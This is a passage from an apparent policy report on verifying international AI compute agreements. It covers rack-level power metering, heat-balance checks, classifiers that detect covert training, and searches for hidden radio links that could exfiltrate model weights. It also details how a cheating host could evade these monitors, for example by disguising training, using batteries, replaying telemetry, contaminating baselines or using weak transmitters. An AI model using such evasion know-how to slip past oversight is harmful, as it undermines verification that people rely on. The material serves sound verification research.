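| Accelerators removed | The chips are in guarded storage | Count of serial numbers in the store | Days to weeks |

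Idle machines still use a fair amount of power. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured an idle Nvidia A100, an accelerator rated at 400 W. It drew 62.9 W before any program had started on it and 96.2 W just after a heavy job, so the verifier has to allow for a range of idle readings.

When a server shuts down, a small management computer inside it stays on so that administrators can start the server again over the network. One command could restart a whole hall of servers. Locking the breaker off prevents this, but many racks have two separate power feeds, so inspectors must lock the breakers on both. They must also disconnect any batteries between the breakers and the machines.

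Removing the chips delays a restart the most. A 100 MW site might hold 600 racks of 72 accelerators, with 18 removable trays in each rack. If two technicians needed 15 minutes to refit a tray, 20 pairs working round the clock would take nearly six days to refit them all. But a tray in a storeroom is easier to carry off than one in a rack.

How slow the restart needs to be depends on how the host might cheat. A host that restarts in secret would need to run its machines for weeks to train a large model, so if a meter detects them within a minute, it hardly matters whether the restart took ten minutes or six days. A slow restart matters more if the host might expel the inspectors and resume openly, because the delay gives the other side time to respond.

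### Where the sensors sit and what they miss

The electricity company's meter sits where the grid connects to the site. It measures all the power the site buys, including power for chillers, lights and offices, but not the power the site generates itself. On-site generation may become more common. Early in 2026 the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make all datacentres supply their own power from off-grid sources, according to the construction magazine ENR. Such a site might have no utility meter. The utility is also usually a company in the host's country, so a foreign verifier would want its own meter on the grid connection and on every generator.

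Sub-metering means measuring electricity separately for each hall, pod or rack. Baker and colleagues suggest putting meters on the power distribution units that feed the servers and protecting them with cameras and tamper-evident packaging. A sub-meter on a rack's feed measures power from any source, whether the grid, a generator or a battery elsewhere on the site. It doesn't measure power from a cable that bypasses it, so inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables. A few standard meters can cover a whole datacentre, but precise readings for individual chips may require a redesigned server, with a sensor between each chip and its power supply.

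A current clamp closes around a cable and detects the magnetic field of the current inside, so nobody has to cut the cable or switch off the machine. It must enclose only conductors that carry current in the same direction, because the fields of outgoing and returning currents cancel. Some clamps respond only to changes in current. They are good at showing how a machine's activity varies over time, but they can't detect a steady direct current, so they can't confirm that a machine supplied by a direct-current cable is off.

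With a thermal camera, which shows surface temperatures, an inspector can scan a row of air-cooled racks in seconds and find the warm one. In liquid-cooled racks, most of the heat leaves through pipes, so surface temperature is a weaker sign that machines are running. Inspectors can also point the cameras at electrical equipment. Power Magazine describes thermal monitors that detect heat building up in switchgear before a breaker trips, and vibration and sound sensors that detect wear in cooling pumps. Operators install these to prevent breakdowns, but the same sensors could show that a circuit that is supposed to be off is warm or that a pump is still running.

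Coolant gauges measure how fast liquid flows through a rack and how much warmer it comes out. They don't measure the heat that leaves in the air, and they react more slowly than an electrical meter because the liquid and the pipes take time to warm up.

Like inspections, sensor readings have to be frequent or unpredictable, as Baker and colleagues note, or the host can prepare for them.

### Why one meter for the site is not enough

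If a site draws 100 MW, even a very good meter, accurate to 0.2%, leaves an uncertainty of 200 kW. A modern rack of 72 accelerators draws about 130 kW, so the verifier can't rule out that one rack is running when it should be off. Using the same meter on a single rack solves this problem, because the uncertainty falls to about 0.26 kW, while each accelerator accounts for about 1.8 kW, or 1/72 of the rack's power.

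| Where the meter sits | Load | Uncertainty at 0.2% | What could run within the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | 100 MW | 200 kW | One and a half racks |
| Hall | 10 MW | 20 kW | 11 accelerators |
| Pod of eight racks | 1.04 MW | 2.1 kW | One accelerator |
| Rack | 130 kW | 0.26 kW | Less than one accelerator |

In practice the site meter performs even worse than this, because the verifier doesn't know exactly how much power the rest of the site should draw. Chillers use more power on hot afternoons, and the legitimate load can change by megawatts within a day.

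A complete shutdown makes the site meter's error much smaller. If the site draws only 2 MW for pumps, lights and security, a 0.2% error is 4 kW. But a single running rack, at 130 kW, would add only 6.5% to the site's draw, and a change in the weather could easily do the same. A rack that is off should draw nothing or a small standby load, so 130 kW would stand out even on a cheap meter fitted to that rack.

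A host could also use backup batteries to get around a meter at the site's edge. Batteries that can power a 100 MW site for five minutes hold about 8.3 MWh, enough to run one 130 kW rack for 64 hours without drawing from the grid. The host could then recharge them slowly. A meter between the batteries and the rack would still record the rack's full draw.

### Checking electricity against heat

A host might still find a way to feed a rack through a cable without a meter. The verifier can look for that by measuring the heat that comes out, because it should match the electricity that went in. For a liquid-cooled rack the heat is

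*Q* = *ṁ* *c* Δ*T*

where *Q* is the heat carried away each second, *ṁ* the mass of coolant flowing through each second, *c* the heat needed to warm one kilogram of it by one degree, and Δ*T* the rise in temperature between inlet and outlet. Water has a *c* of about 4.19 kJ per kilogram per kelvin (a kelvin is the same size as a degree Celsius). If the rack draws 130 kW and the water comes out 10 K warmer, the flow must be

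*ṁ* = 130 / (4.19 × 10) ≈ 3.1 kg per second

or about 186 litres a minute. If the electricity meter shows 100 kW while the water carries away 130 kW, some 30 kW is reaching the rack by another route. If the meter shows more than the heat, then either heat is leaving in some other way or the cable also feeds a machine somewhere else.

The check is less precise than a good electricity meter. With thermometers accurate to 0.1 K, the measured temperature rise could be wrong by up to 0.2 K, which is 2% of a 10 K rise. A 1% error in the flow measurement brings the total error to about 4 kW, or roughly the power of two accelerators. The host can increase the error by pumping the water faster. At five times the flow, the water warms by only 2 K, so the same 0.2 K error is 10% of the rise, or 13 kW. The verifier would therefore want an agreed limit on the flow.

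The verifier also has to know what the coolant contains. Many operators add glycol, which lowers *c*, so a verifier who assumed pure water could overestimate the heat by 6 or 7%. Some heat also leaves by air, even in liquid-cooled racks. If that share is 15%, the water in the example carries only about 110 kW, and the verifier has to measure the heat leaving by air or agree on an allowance for it.

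Like electricity, heat is best measured at the rack. A gauge on the chillers could easily miss one rack, since the temperature of the cooling loop drifts anyway. The Vantage site's closed loop holds 11.8 million gallons of water, and warming it by one degree Celsius takes about 52 MWh, which is more heat than a 130 kW rack gives off in two weeks.

### Measuring from outside

If the host won't admit inspectors, the verifier has to measure from a distance. Wasil and colleagues consider infrared satellite images promising because the heat from a large group of chips is hard to mask. They also suggest getting data on the grid's load from spies or from devices that measure grid activity. Economists have similarly used gaps between China's reported growth and its energy use to argue that the country had exaggerated its growth.

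A host could evade these methods by ordinary but expensive means. According to Wasil and colleagues, it could build underground, pump the heat into a large body of water, or disguise the datacentre as another kind of energy-intensive facility. Satellites can also take pictures only when they pass over, and clouds can block the view.

Outside measurements seem good enough to tell a 100 MW site at full power from one that has shut down. This would suit the kind of pause that David (in Somerville) expects from a treaty signed today, with whole datacentres closed. Outside measurements can't verify an agreement that leaves most of a site running, because sunlight and weather change a roof's temperature far more than one extra rack would.

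### How training differs from answering users

If a machine is allowed to run, the verifier may instead want to check whether it is answering users, as declared, or secretly training a model.

Training repeats three steps thousands of times. The chips run the model forward on a batch of examples, work backwards to find how each weight should change, and update the weights. Answering users takes only the forward step. The backward step needs about twice as many operations as the forward step. The speed of the update depends mainly on the memory, so the chip's power drops briefly each time the weights are updated.

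Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the current to one Nvidia H200 accelerator with a clamp around its supply cable. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip trained or ran 17 open models, or did one of 25 other activities, including idling. A classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that weren't in its training data. The recordings had ten million samples a second, but keeping only one in 256 hardly affected the result, so a verifier could probably use cheaper equipment.

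Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier to detect training from readings that Nvidia GPUs already report, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their data cover 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including jobs spread over as many as eight GPUs. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy, and wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. When they tested it on a type of datacentre chip that was not in its training data, its accuracy usually stayed above 90%.

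These readings are free to collect, but they reach the verifier through software that the host controls. A host could replay old, innocuous readings while it trains a model. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a future security feature in the chip prevents this. Using the verifier's own clamp avoids that assumption, but someone has to install and guard it.

### Hosts that disguise their training

Both teams also played the part of a cheating host. Over five rounds, Rahman and Tajdari devised new disguises and retrained the classifier to catch them, ending with 20 families of disguise. To imitate a trick the verifier hasn't thought of, they trained the classifier on all but one family and tested it on the one left out. It caught 92% on average, but the rate fell to between 43% and 87% for the hardest families.

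Gargiulo and Kulp tried four disguises and made another 680 recordings. They tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, and it detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The exception mixed ordinary inference with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on and leaves the model's main weights unchanged. The classifier detected this disguise between 48% and 88% of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during the update raised this to at least 98%. However, they devised the rule after seeing the disguise, so the lower figures better indicate how well a verifier would detect a new one.

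The four disguises also cut the host's training speed by between 28% and 69%. A host might accept that for a project it considers vital, but it would need more chips or more time, and either would give the verifier more chances to catch it.

### Comparing a machine with its own record

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought it would be difficult to classify workloads from power readings when the host is a state. They were more hopeful about cases where a verifier has temporary access to the host's code. The verifier could record the power readings of each permitted job on the host's own chips and later flag any that differ. To cheat, the host would then have to imitate a particular declared job, which is harder than avoiding readings that look like training.

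Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this idea on 23.4 hours of supply-current measurements from one H200 GPU. He fitted a model only to permitted work (reading prompts, generating replies and sitting idle), and it flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows that contained training. He then hid 188 episodes of training, some lasting only about five seconds, among declared inference. The monitor detected all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of work with no hidden training.

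This result is much better than the 2024 judgement suggested, but it comes from one chip and one small model, and the disguises weren't tuned to beat this monitor. One false alarm is also too few to estimate a rate. If the observed rate held, a site with 40,000 accelerators would produce over 100,000 false alarms a day. A large site would need a stricter rule, or one that combines evidence from many chips before raising an alarm.

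The weak point is the reference recording. If the inspectors forget to record idle machines, the alarm is on almost constantly while a machine is idle, so they soon notice the mistake. Kimpson found that it is more dangerous for training to contaminate the reference. When training made up only about 5% of the recordings that set the alarm threshold, the monitor stopped detecting one form of hidden training altogether, and honest work raised no extra alarms that would reveal the problem. Testing the monitor with ordinary training would not reveal it either, because the monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training. The inspectors would therefore need to control everything that runs on the chip while they record the reference.

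### One meter for a whole cluster

Putting a clamp on every accelerator would take tens of thousands of clamps, but a large training run may also be detectable from much further away because its chips work in step. About once a second, they all stop computing to exchange results, and the whole cluster's power falls by around 30% during each pause. Chips handling user requests do not pause together in this way.

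Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for this rhythm. It can't just look for one fixed frequency, since a slow or overheating chip delays all the others and the rhythm drifts. They borrowed a method from sonar and from the search for gravitational waves. The detector cuts five minutes of readings into overlapping 16-second frames and measures how strong each frequency is in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

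score = (strength summed along the path − *λ* × frequency steps the path jumps) / number of frames

A frequency's strength here is the logarithm of its power relative to the typical power in that frame. The penalty *λ* stops the path from jumping between unrelated bits of noise. If the best score exceeds a threshold, the detector reports training.

The meter doesn't have to be specialised, but it must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With such a meter, the detector found at least 96% of undisguised runs, with false alarms in 1% of five-minute windows of honest use. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. A billing meter that records a total every quarter of an hour is too slow.

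They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm, most of which had little effect. The best one varied the amount of work in each training step and hid training in 73% of five-minute windows. But a real run lasts for days, so evidence builds up. When they combined all the windows in a day, they caught 87% of the runs that used this method, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% a day. In a small test, varying the work also meant that the host needed 93% more computation to train an equally good model.

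An 87% chance of exposure on the first day looks like a strong deterrent to a covert adversary. But nearly all of the remaining 13% of runs had rhythms at which this test would never catch the disguise, however long it ran, so a host that could choose its rhythm might escape detection much more often than average.

The study's main limitation is that all its power readings are simulated, because measurements from large datacentres are proprietary. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but nobody has checked the inference part against real power traces.

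A battery or similar store could also flatten the load without slowing the training, by discharging during each burst of computing and recharging during each pause. An operator might install one for innocent reasons, since these swings in power cause problems for the electricity grid. The verifier could still see the pattern by putting a meter between the store and the chips, or on the store itself, because its charging would follow the same rhythm. If the store is inside the rack, the meter has to be there too.

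Harmless activity can also set off the detector. Large batches of inference may have a regular rhythm, as may the circuits that manage a chip's power. The verifier could keep a list of known harmless rhythms at each site, but a host that learned the list could try to make its training match one of them.

### How much computation a meter can miss

Some proposed rules limit the amount of computation, whatever it is for. It seems natural to read that off the electricity bill, since every operation costs energy. The difficulty is that operations don't all cost the same. On the A100, Kimpson and colleagues measured costs from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). The main cause is the number format, because multiplying long, precise numbers takes more energy than multiplying short ones. The total energy over any period is

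*E* = *r*₁*C*₁ + *r*₂*C*₂ + *E*₀

where *C*₁ is the number of declared operations and *r*₁ the energy each one takes, *C*₂ and *r*₂ are the same for hidden operations, and *E*₀ is the overhead, such as idle power. The meter gives only *E*. A host can do its declared work more cheaply than the verifier has to allow for, then spend the difference on hidden work.

They assumed that the verifier can at least check the format of the declared work. Even then, a host could in the worst case hide 1.16 times as many operations as the whole machine could do in the declared format. This happens when the declared work takes up 42% of the machine's capacity, because hidden work in a shorter format can run twice as fast in the remaining 58% of the time (0.58 × 2 = 1.16). This is an upper limit that perhaps no real schedule could reach. But they also built pairs of runs, one honest and one cheating, that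 used the same total energy, and the cheating runs hid up to 0.41 of a machine's capacity.

The limit falls when the verifier has more information. If the verifier repeats the declared work on its own hardware and measures the energy used, the limit falls to about 0.34. This works only if the verifier knows the clock speed of the host's chips, because speed changes the energy per operation. Without it, the limit stays near 1. No method of checking the clock speed is ready to deploy, though an antenna beside the rack might detect it. With every extra assumption considered, including one about what kind of work the host would want to hide, the limit falls to 0.059. All these figures come from the built-in energy counter of one model of chip, and an outside meter would probably do worse.

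A site's total energy use can show that it is too small for some forbidden project, but not that a busy site is doing no undeclared work. For compute accounting, Baker and colleagues suggest counting the hours that chips are active, which a meter can measure more reliably. To convert declared work into hours, the verifier has to estimate how efficiently the host uses its chips, which ranges from under 1% to around 90% of what a chip could do. If the estimate is too high, an honest host can't account for all its active hours, and if it is too low, a host has spare hours in which to hide work.

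### What power data cannot show

Inspectors can't tell from power readings which model is running, who is using it or for what purpose. If a host swaps an approved model for a forbidden one of the same size and design, the machines would probably draw nearly the same current. If the host uses the approved model for a banned purpose, such as a covert influence campaign, the readings may not change at all. This is why *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* argues that measuring only the total computation, or the split between training and inference, isn't enough to verify compliance with rules about which models may run and what they may do.

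Power readings also can't confirm that the declared work took place. A machine could use the expected amount of energy on pointless arithmetic, and the host could present results it computed elsewhere.

This coarseness is also part of the sensors' appeal. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers that the research organisation FAR.AI co-hosted in May. It suggests that rival states might accept analogue sensors more readily because these sensors reveal less commercially valuable information, although detailed power traces may still expose some secrets. Rack meters look especially easy to agree on early, since they can show that a machine is off without anyone having to interpret a trace.

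## Finding hidden radio transmitters

A power meter can show that a rack is running, but not where its data goes. Network taps monitor the declared cables, which a radio link would bypass. At 100 megabits a second, a modest speed for Wi-Fi, a link could carry the weights of a model with 70 billion parameters (about 70 gigabytes at one byte each) out of the building in roughly an hour and a half. A link into the building could bring in an undeclared model, and a link between two pods could let them share an undeclared job.

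The host may not need to smuggle in a transmitter. Computer parts give off weak radio waves as they work, and software can vary these waves to send data. MIRI cites an experiment in which ordinary memory chips sent 100,000 bits a second through a 15 cm concrete wall. At that rate, sending out the same model would take about two months.

A verifier can block such signals or mask them with noise, but only finding the transmitter provides physical evidence of cheating. The methods for finding one come from counter-surveillance, which includes detecting hidden microphones and cameras. The UK National Authority for Counter-Eavesdropping (UK NACE) has provided monitoring for British government departments for more than 50 years, according to FCDO Services' *Monitoring*. Unlike those departments, a datacentre's host may not want the search to succeed, because it might have planted the transmitter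 itself.

### Recording the normal background

A datacentre is full of radio signals even when it has no hidden transmitters. Some come from outside sources such as phone masts and broadcasters, and others from devices and machines indoors. The verifier therefore first surveys the site, measuring the power at each frequency in many places and at different times of day.

ComSec LLC's *TSCM Services Description* (2018) describes what one professional search covers. One of the firm's instruments measures signals from 10 kHz to 24 GHz, and another goes down to 1 Hz. The team also tests power sockets and telephone cables, because a device can transmit along a building's own wiring. It then uses a thermal camera to check switches, sockets and suspended ceilings for signs that someone has installed or moved something.

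The best time for a first survey is before the machines arrive. According to FCDO Services' *Construction security*, UK NACE monitors radio signals around the clock while sensitive government buildings are being built, and compares a baseline from the start with a final inspection. A verifier could do the same at a datacentre under construction. If the datacentre is already running, a hidden transmitter might be active during the first survey and be recorded as normal. Kimpson found the same weakness in power monitoring, where a little training in the reference recording could stop the monitor from detecting training. The verifier can reduce this risk in a radio survey by tracing every signal to its source and repeating the survey with the machines switched off.

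A shutdown makes the whole task easier. Idle halls are quieter, and a rack that is off has no reason to transmit anything.

### Removing or registering legitimate transmitters

NPSA's *Data hall risks for owners* (2023) warns that many ordinary products contain radio transmitters, including fire alarms, door locks and Wi-Fi equipment. An attacker can interfere with these devices or use them as cover, since one more signal in a crowded Wi-Fi or Bluetooth band is hard to notice. A hidden device inside ordinary equipment might also send data out through a nearby internet access point. NPSA advises owners to avoid wireless fire detection and other smart systems where they can.

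It also suggests that staff and visitors hand in their phones before entering sensitive areas. Lockers at the entrance make this easier, and anyone who needs a phone for safety can carry one without extra functions. NPSA proposes keeping a register of devices that have to come in and controlling their entry and exit. The advice for customers in CPNI's *The data hall* adds that security cameras may have their own Wi-Fi connections.

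The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which aims to protect AI developers from the most capable states, goes further and bans all wireless devices from the zones that hold protected models. A ban also simplifies the search, since any signal from inside the zone is then suspicious.

A complete ban may be hard to keep in a working datacentre. Bastille's *Wireless Airspace Cybersecurity* lists temperature, humidity and airflow sensors among the wireless devices found there, and maintenance crews may need radios. The register could record the location, frequency, power and usual hours of each device that stays. An American military rule, reproduced in cyber.trackr.live's *General Wireless Policy Security Technical Implementation Guide*, requires sites to list their approved wireless devices because a good list makes rogue devices easier to find.

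A registered wireless device can still be used to smuggle out data. A wireless thermometer needs to send only a few bytes a minute, so a verifier could flag one that transmits constantly. But if its messages are encrypted, the verifier can't tell whether they contain temperatures or something else. Replacing it with a wired thermometer avoids this problem.

### How strong a signal reaches the receiver

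Engineers draw up a link budget to work out whether a receiver can detect a transmitter. Suppose a transmitter sends 1 mW, about as much as a weak Bluetooth device, at 2.4 GHz, and the receiver is 20 metres away with nothing in between. Engineers measure power in dBm, or decibels relative to 1 mW, so the transmitter's power is 0 dBm.

The signal weakens as it spreads out. In free space the loss in decibels is

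*L* = 20 log₁₀(4π*d* / *λ*)

where *d* is the distance and *λ* the wavelength, which is 0.125 metres at 2.4 GHz. Here 4π*d*/*λ* is about 2,011, so the loss is about 66 dB. With simple antennas that add no gain, the signal arrives at

0 − 66 = −66 dBm

which is about a quarter of a billionth of a watt.

The receiver also picks up noise. At room temperature, heat alone produces −174 dBm in every hertz of bandwidth. A band of 1 MHz contains a million hertz, which adds 60 dB, and the electronics of an ordinary receiver add about 6 dB more:

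−174 + 60 + 6 = −108 dBm

The difference between −66 and −108 is a signal-to-noise ratio of 42 dB, so the signal is about 16,000 times as strong as the noise.

The verifier can't use all of that margin, because noise fluctuates and occasionally looks like a signal. CRFS's *TSCM RFeye Guard* describes a fixed receiver that covers frequencies up to 40 GHz and scans almost 400 GHz a second, so a full pass takes about a tenth of a second. With one reading for each 1 MHz slice, the receiver takes about 35 billion readings a day. If the alarm goes off whenever a single reading is 11.4 dB above the average noise, noise alone will cause about 35,000 false alarms a day. Raising the threshold to 14 dB cuts this to less than one a day. In the example, the signal is still 28 dB above that threshold.

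### What reduces the margin

Each doubling of distance reduces the margin by only 6 dB, but metal reduces it much more. IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* says that a metallic enclosure weakens outgoing fields by tens of decibels. The losses for racks, walls and enclosures in this table are illustrative.

| Change from the example | Loss | Signal-to-noise ratio | Above the 14 dB threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
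| None | 0 dB | 42 dB | Yes |
| Receiver 200 metres away | 20 dB | 22 dB | Yes |
| Racks and a wall in between | 30 dB | 12 dB | No |
| Signal spread over 1 GHz | 30 dB | 12 dB | No |
| Racks, a wall and a spread signal | 60 dB | −18 dB | No |
| Metal enclosure around the transmitter | 60 dB | −18 dB | No |

Racks reflect radio waves as well as blocking them. The reflections can strengthen or cancel each other, so the signal may change by many decibels when the receiver moves a few centimetres, which is one reason to use several receivers. The machines also produce radio noise, which in a busy hall can be well above −108 dBm.

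Transmitting over a very wide band reduces the margin. If the signal is spread over 1 GHz, each 1 MHz slice contains only a thousandth of its power. The receiver can make up for some of this by averaging many readings, which evens out random fluctuations but not a steady signal. However, the verifier must know how strong the noise should be. If the background normally drifts by 1 dB, a signal more than about 6 dB below the noise will be lost in the drift, however long the receiver averages. A careful baseline survey therefore lets the equipment detect weaker signals.

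Brief transmissions are just as strong, but they may end before the receiver scans their frequency. A receiver that returns to each frequency every tenth of a second has about a 1% chance of catching a burst lasting a thousandth of a second. CRFS says its system is designed to intercept every unauthorised transmission in real time, but one receiver scanning at the stated speed can't guarantee that for such short bursts. Short bursts might get a brief message out unnoticed, but probably not a whole model, because each carries so little data. At 100 megabits a second, sending the 70-billion-parameter model would take 5.6 million bursts. If the bursts are strong enough to detect, just 300 of them at random times would give the verifier about a 95% chance of catching at least one.

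### When both ends of the link are indoors

*Radio Frequency Spectrum Analysis*, a page by a counter-surveillance firm, points out that the searcher is usually closer to the bug than the eavesdropper is, and so gets a stronger signal. The same holds for someone searching inside a datacentre for a transmitter that sends data to a van outside the fence.

A link between two nearby racks seems to be the hardest case for radio monitoring. If the host's receiver is one metre from the transmitter and the verifier's is 20 metres away, the verifier gets a signal 26 dB weaker than the host does. The link can then work well at a power that the verifier can't detect from across the hall.

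MIRI's design places an antenna inside each pod's metal enclosure, pointed at the racks, and uses metal sheets between the racks to block short-range signals. The antenna has to be inside because the enclosure would block the host's signals from reaching a receiver in the hall. MIRI also suggests that the verifier keep the exact sensitivity of its sensors secret, so that the host can't work out which signals would go undetected. This may be hard to do if the host is allowed to inspect the equipment.

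### Locating the source

When a signal does not match the record, the verifier checks it against the register, then tries to locate it. Fixed receivers can estimate a rough position by comparing signal strengths, since in open air a signal from twice as far away arrives 6 dB weaker. They can also compare arrival times. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a nanosecond, so receivers synchronised to within 10 nanoseconds can locate a transmitter to within a few metres. Reflections from the racks make both methods less accurate.

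Someone then has to walk over with a handheld detector. Corporate Defense Strategies (2003) describes one with two antennas whose readings cancel out when the source is more than about 20 feet away, so strong signals from elsewhere in a city hardly affect it. Close to a transmitter, one antenna picks up more than the other and the needle swings towards the stronger signal. If the detector leads to a rack but the team can't see a device, switching off one server at a time may show which one contains it, although the host loses computing time.

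Under the US Department of Defense's *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)* (2014), staff who find a suspected device should secure the area, stop anyone from removing the device, and discuss it only somewhere else over secure channels. Work in the area should carry on as usual so that the spies don't notice the discovery. The National Security Agency aims to deliver a first analysis within 10 business days of receiving the material and a final report within 60.

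A verifier in a foreign datacentre could copy only part of this. The host's escorts would see the search, so it wouldn't stay secret for long. It makes more sense for the two sides to agree beforehand that nobody moves anything in or out of the affected pod until both have examined the device. Otherwise the device might disappear while the two governments argue, as the railcars at Votkinsk did.

### Fixed receivers or periodic sweeps

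A sweep is a visit by a specialist team with portable equipment. According to FCDO Services' *Technical Surveillance Countermeasures (TSCM)*, UK NACE's teams look for suspicious items, hiding places, signs of disturbance, and anomalies in radio signals and sound. They also check whether people follow rules such as leaving their phones outside.

A two-day sweep every quarter covers only about 2% of the year and, like any inspection, achieves little if the host knows the dates. CRFS's *Technical surveillance countermeasures* notes that sweeps also miss brief, infrequent transmissions and signals close to a much stronger one, and describes sweeps as ineffective on their own. Bastille (2024) makes a similar case and adds that fixed sensors are more sensitive than handheld ones. Both companies sell fixed systems, so they have a commercial interest in this argument, but the point about timing is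 still valid.

| | Periodic sweep | Fixed receivers |
|---|---|---|
| Time covered | A few days a year | All year, apart from faults |
| Area covered | Any rack the team can approach | Wherever signals reach a receiver strongly enough |
| Devices that are switched off | A physical search may find them | Missed until they transmit |
| False alarms | Few, because experts check each signal on the spot | More, because any forgotten phone can cause one |
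| Staffing | A specialist team for each visit | Someone on call at all hours |

Eight receivers in a regular grid could cover a hall of 100 by 50 metres, with no point on the floor more than 18 metres from a receiver. They would probably detect a phone or a Wi-Fi device, but not a very weak link between neighbouring racks.

Most false alarms will come from real but harmless transmitters. If 1% of the people at a campus the size of Vantage's forgot to hand in a phone or watch on a given day, there would be about four alarms to investigate. A cheating host could exploit this by letting staff be careless until the guards stop taking alarms seriously.

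Sensors that decode known types of signal avoid some false alarms. Military Embedded Systems criticises detectors placed in lobbies for their false alarms, and argues that if a sensor has decoded a Wi-Fi or Bluetooth packet, a wireless device certainly sent it. However, a government building a covert transmitter has no reason to use a standard format, so the system also has to detect unfamiliar signals by comparing them with what it expects. Common Criteria's *PP-Module for Wireless Intrusion Detection/Prevention System*, a set of requirements for certifying such products, describes both approaches, but its main use case is ordinary Wi-Fi. Some office Wi-Fi systems can also detect rogue access points, though CRFS's *In-building enterprise RF monitoring* notes that they generally cover only certain unlicensed bands.

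Fixed receivers still need specialists. The Department of Defense lets commanders install monitoring equipment only if they pay for training, operation and a plan for responding to alerts, and only qualified people may run it. Sweeps are also scarce, since the department doesn't automatically repeat them at every facility. A datacentre could sensibly run fixed receivers all the time and add surprise sweeps, which could also check that nobody has covered or moved the receivers.

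### Experience in working datacentres

Operators have started to install fixed monitoring. The American firm Bastille (2026) announced in February that it would deploy its system across the AI datacentres of the cloud company Oracle. Sensors locate transmitters, and software classifies them by type and activity and checks whether they are authorised. According to Bastille, the sensors detect signals from mobile phones, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and connected devices, and emit none. They don't read the content of transmissions, which should make them easier for a host to accept.

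It is unclear how far the rollout has progressed. The first announcement described a plan to deploy the system, but one published five days later described the system as already in place worldwide. Data Centre Magazine reported in April that the project includes 37 AI datacentres that Oracle plans to build. None of these accounts gives a detection or false-alarm rate.

Oracle's use of continuous monitoring shows that operators consider it practical at datacentre scale. But Oracle is looking for intruders and careless visitors in its own buildings, and a transmitter designed by a state and hidden with the owner's help would be much harder to catch. MIRI's arrangement of antennas inside pod enclosures is still only a design, and MIRI expects the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and attack it before relying on it.

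### Reading the computers' own emissions

The same kind of receiver could also help check a computer's software. Electronic devices unintentionally emit radio waves, known as Van Eck radiation, while they process code. Spies have long tried to steal information from these emissions. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes using them to check that nobody has changed the software.

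Mittelsteadt has military systems such as drones in mind. Inspectors would first confirm that a drone complies with the rules, such as a ban on AI controlling its weapons. They would then attach a sensor and record the emissions while the drone runs its approved code, to build a "dictionary" of expected patterns. If the sensor later detected a pattern that wasn't in the dictionary, it would alert the inspectors, who would return to find out why.

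The sensor wouldn't reveal which program was running, because a computer does many things at once and its mixed emissions can't be interpreted without detailed knowledge of the processor. Mittelsteadt counts this as an advantage, since owners can accept the sensor without exposing their code. To show that the idea could work, he cites a project in which researchers funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, detected malware from such emissions more than 99% of the time. He gives no false-alarm rate, though, and the sensor he proposes for AI verification doesn't exist yet.

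Unlike a drone's software, which may stay the same for months, a datacentre's changes constantly as operators update programs, swap models and move jobs between machines. Each change could produce new emission patterns. Thousands of similar machines also run side by side, so an antenna would have to be very close to one machine to separate its emissions from its neighbours'. Jamming inside the enclosure would make this harder, unless the verifier could pause the noise or subtract it.

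The method might suit narrower questions better, such as how fast a chip's clock is running. It could also supplement a clamp sensor on the power cable in checking whether a machine is training a model.

Mittelsteadt also warns that emissions change as chips age, and that power lines, radar jammers and other stray fields can alter the sensor's readings. Learning systems may add further variation because their models change and they process such varied data. Inspectors would therefore have to update the dictionary from time to time, and the host could use each update to get forbidden work recorded as normal.

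## Limiting what a hidden link could carry

A radio receiver can detect only signals that stand out from the noise, so a host could hide a link by keeping its signal very weak. Designers therefore also try to ensure that any link too weak to detect is too slow to be much use. MIRI would tolerate a few thousand bits a second. A link running at 5,000 bits a second is 20,000 times slower than a modest Wi-Fi link.

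Blocking every signal is probably impossible. Some magnetic signals pass through metal, and in one experiment that MIRI cites, they carried 40 bits a second out of a metal cage to a receiver 1.5 metres away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) calls trying to stop every bit "likely futile". But the signals that are hardest to stop tend to be slow. At 40 bits a second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than 400 years.

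Governments have rooms that leak almost nothing. But manufacturers make some of the parts, such as power filters, in small numbers and mostly by hand, so nobody could quickly fit them to every pod in a country.

### How noise limits a link

The Shannon–Hartley theorem gives the highest rate at which anyone can send data over a noisy path:

*C* = *B* log₂(1 + SNR)

- *C* is the capacity of the path, in bits per second.
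- *B* is the bandwidth, meaning the width of the range of frequencies the link uses, in hertz.
- SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio at the receiver, written here as a plain ratio and not in decibels.
- log₂ is the logarithm to base 2, so log₂ 8 is 3.

The radio link in the earlier example had a signal-to-noise ratio of about 16,000 (42 dB) in a band of 1 MHz. The most it could carry is

*C* = 1,000,000 × log₂(16,001) ≈ 14 million bits per second

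The theorem is useful to a verifier because the limit holds however skilled the host's engineers are. The verifier only has to estimate how much bandwidth they can use and how strong their signal can be compared with the noise. Real links usually carry less than the limit.

The formula also explains why magnetic signals that pass through thick metal carry data slowly. Metal blocks high frequencies more than low ones. In one measurement, nothing above 100 kHz got through a centimetre of copper, which leaves the host very little bandwidth. MIRI's design doesn't try to block such paths, or other slow ones such as changes in temperature.

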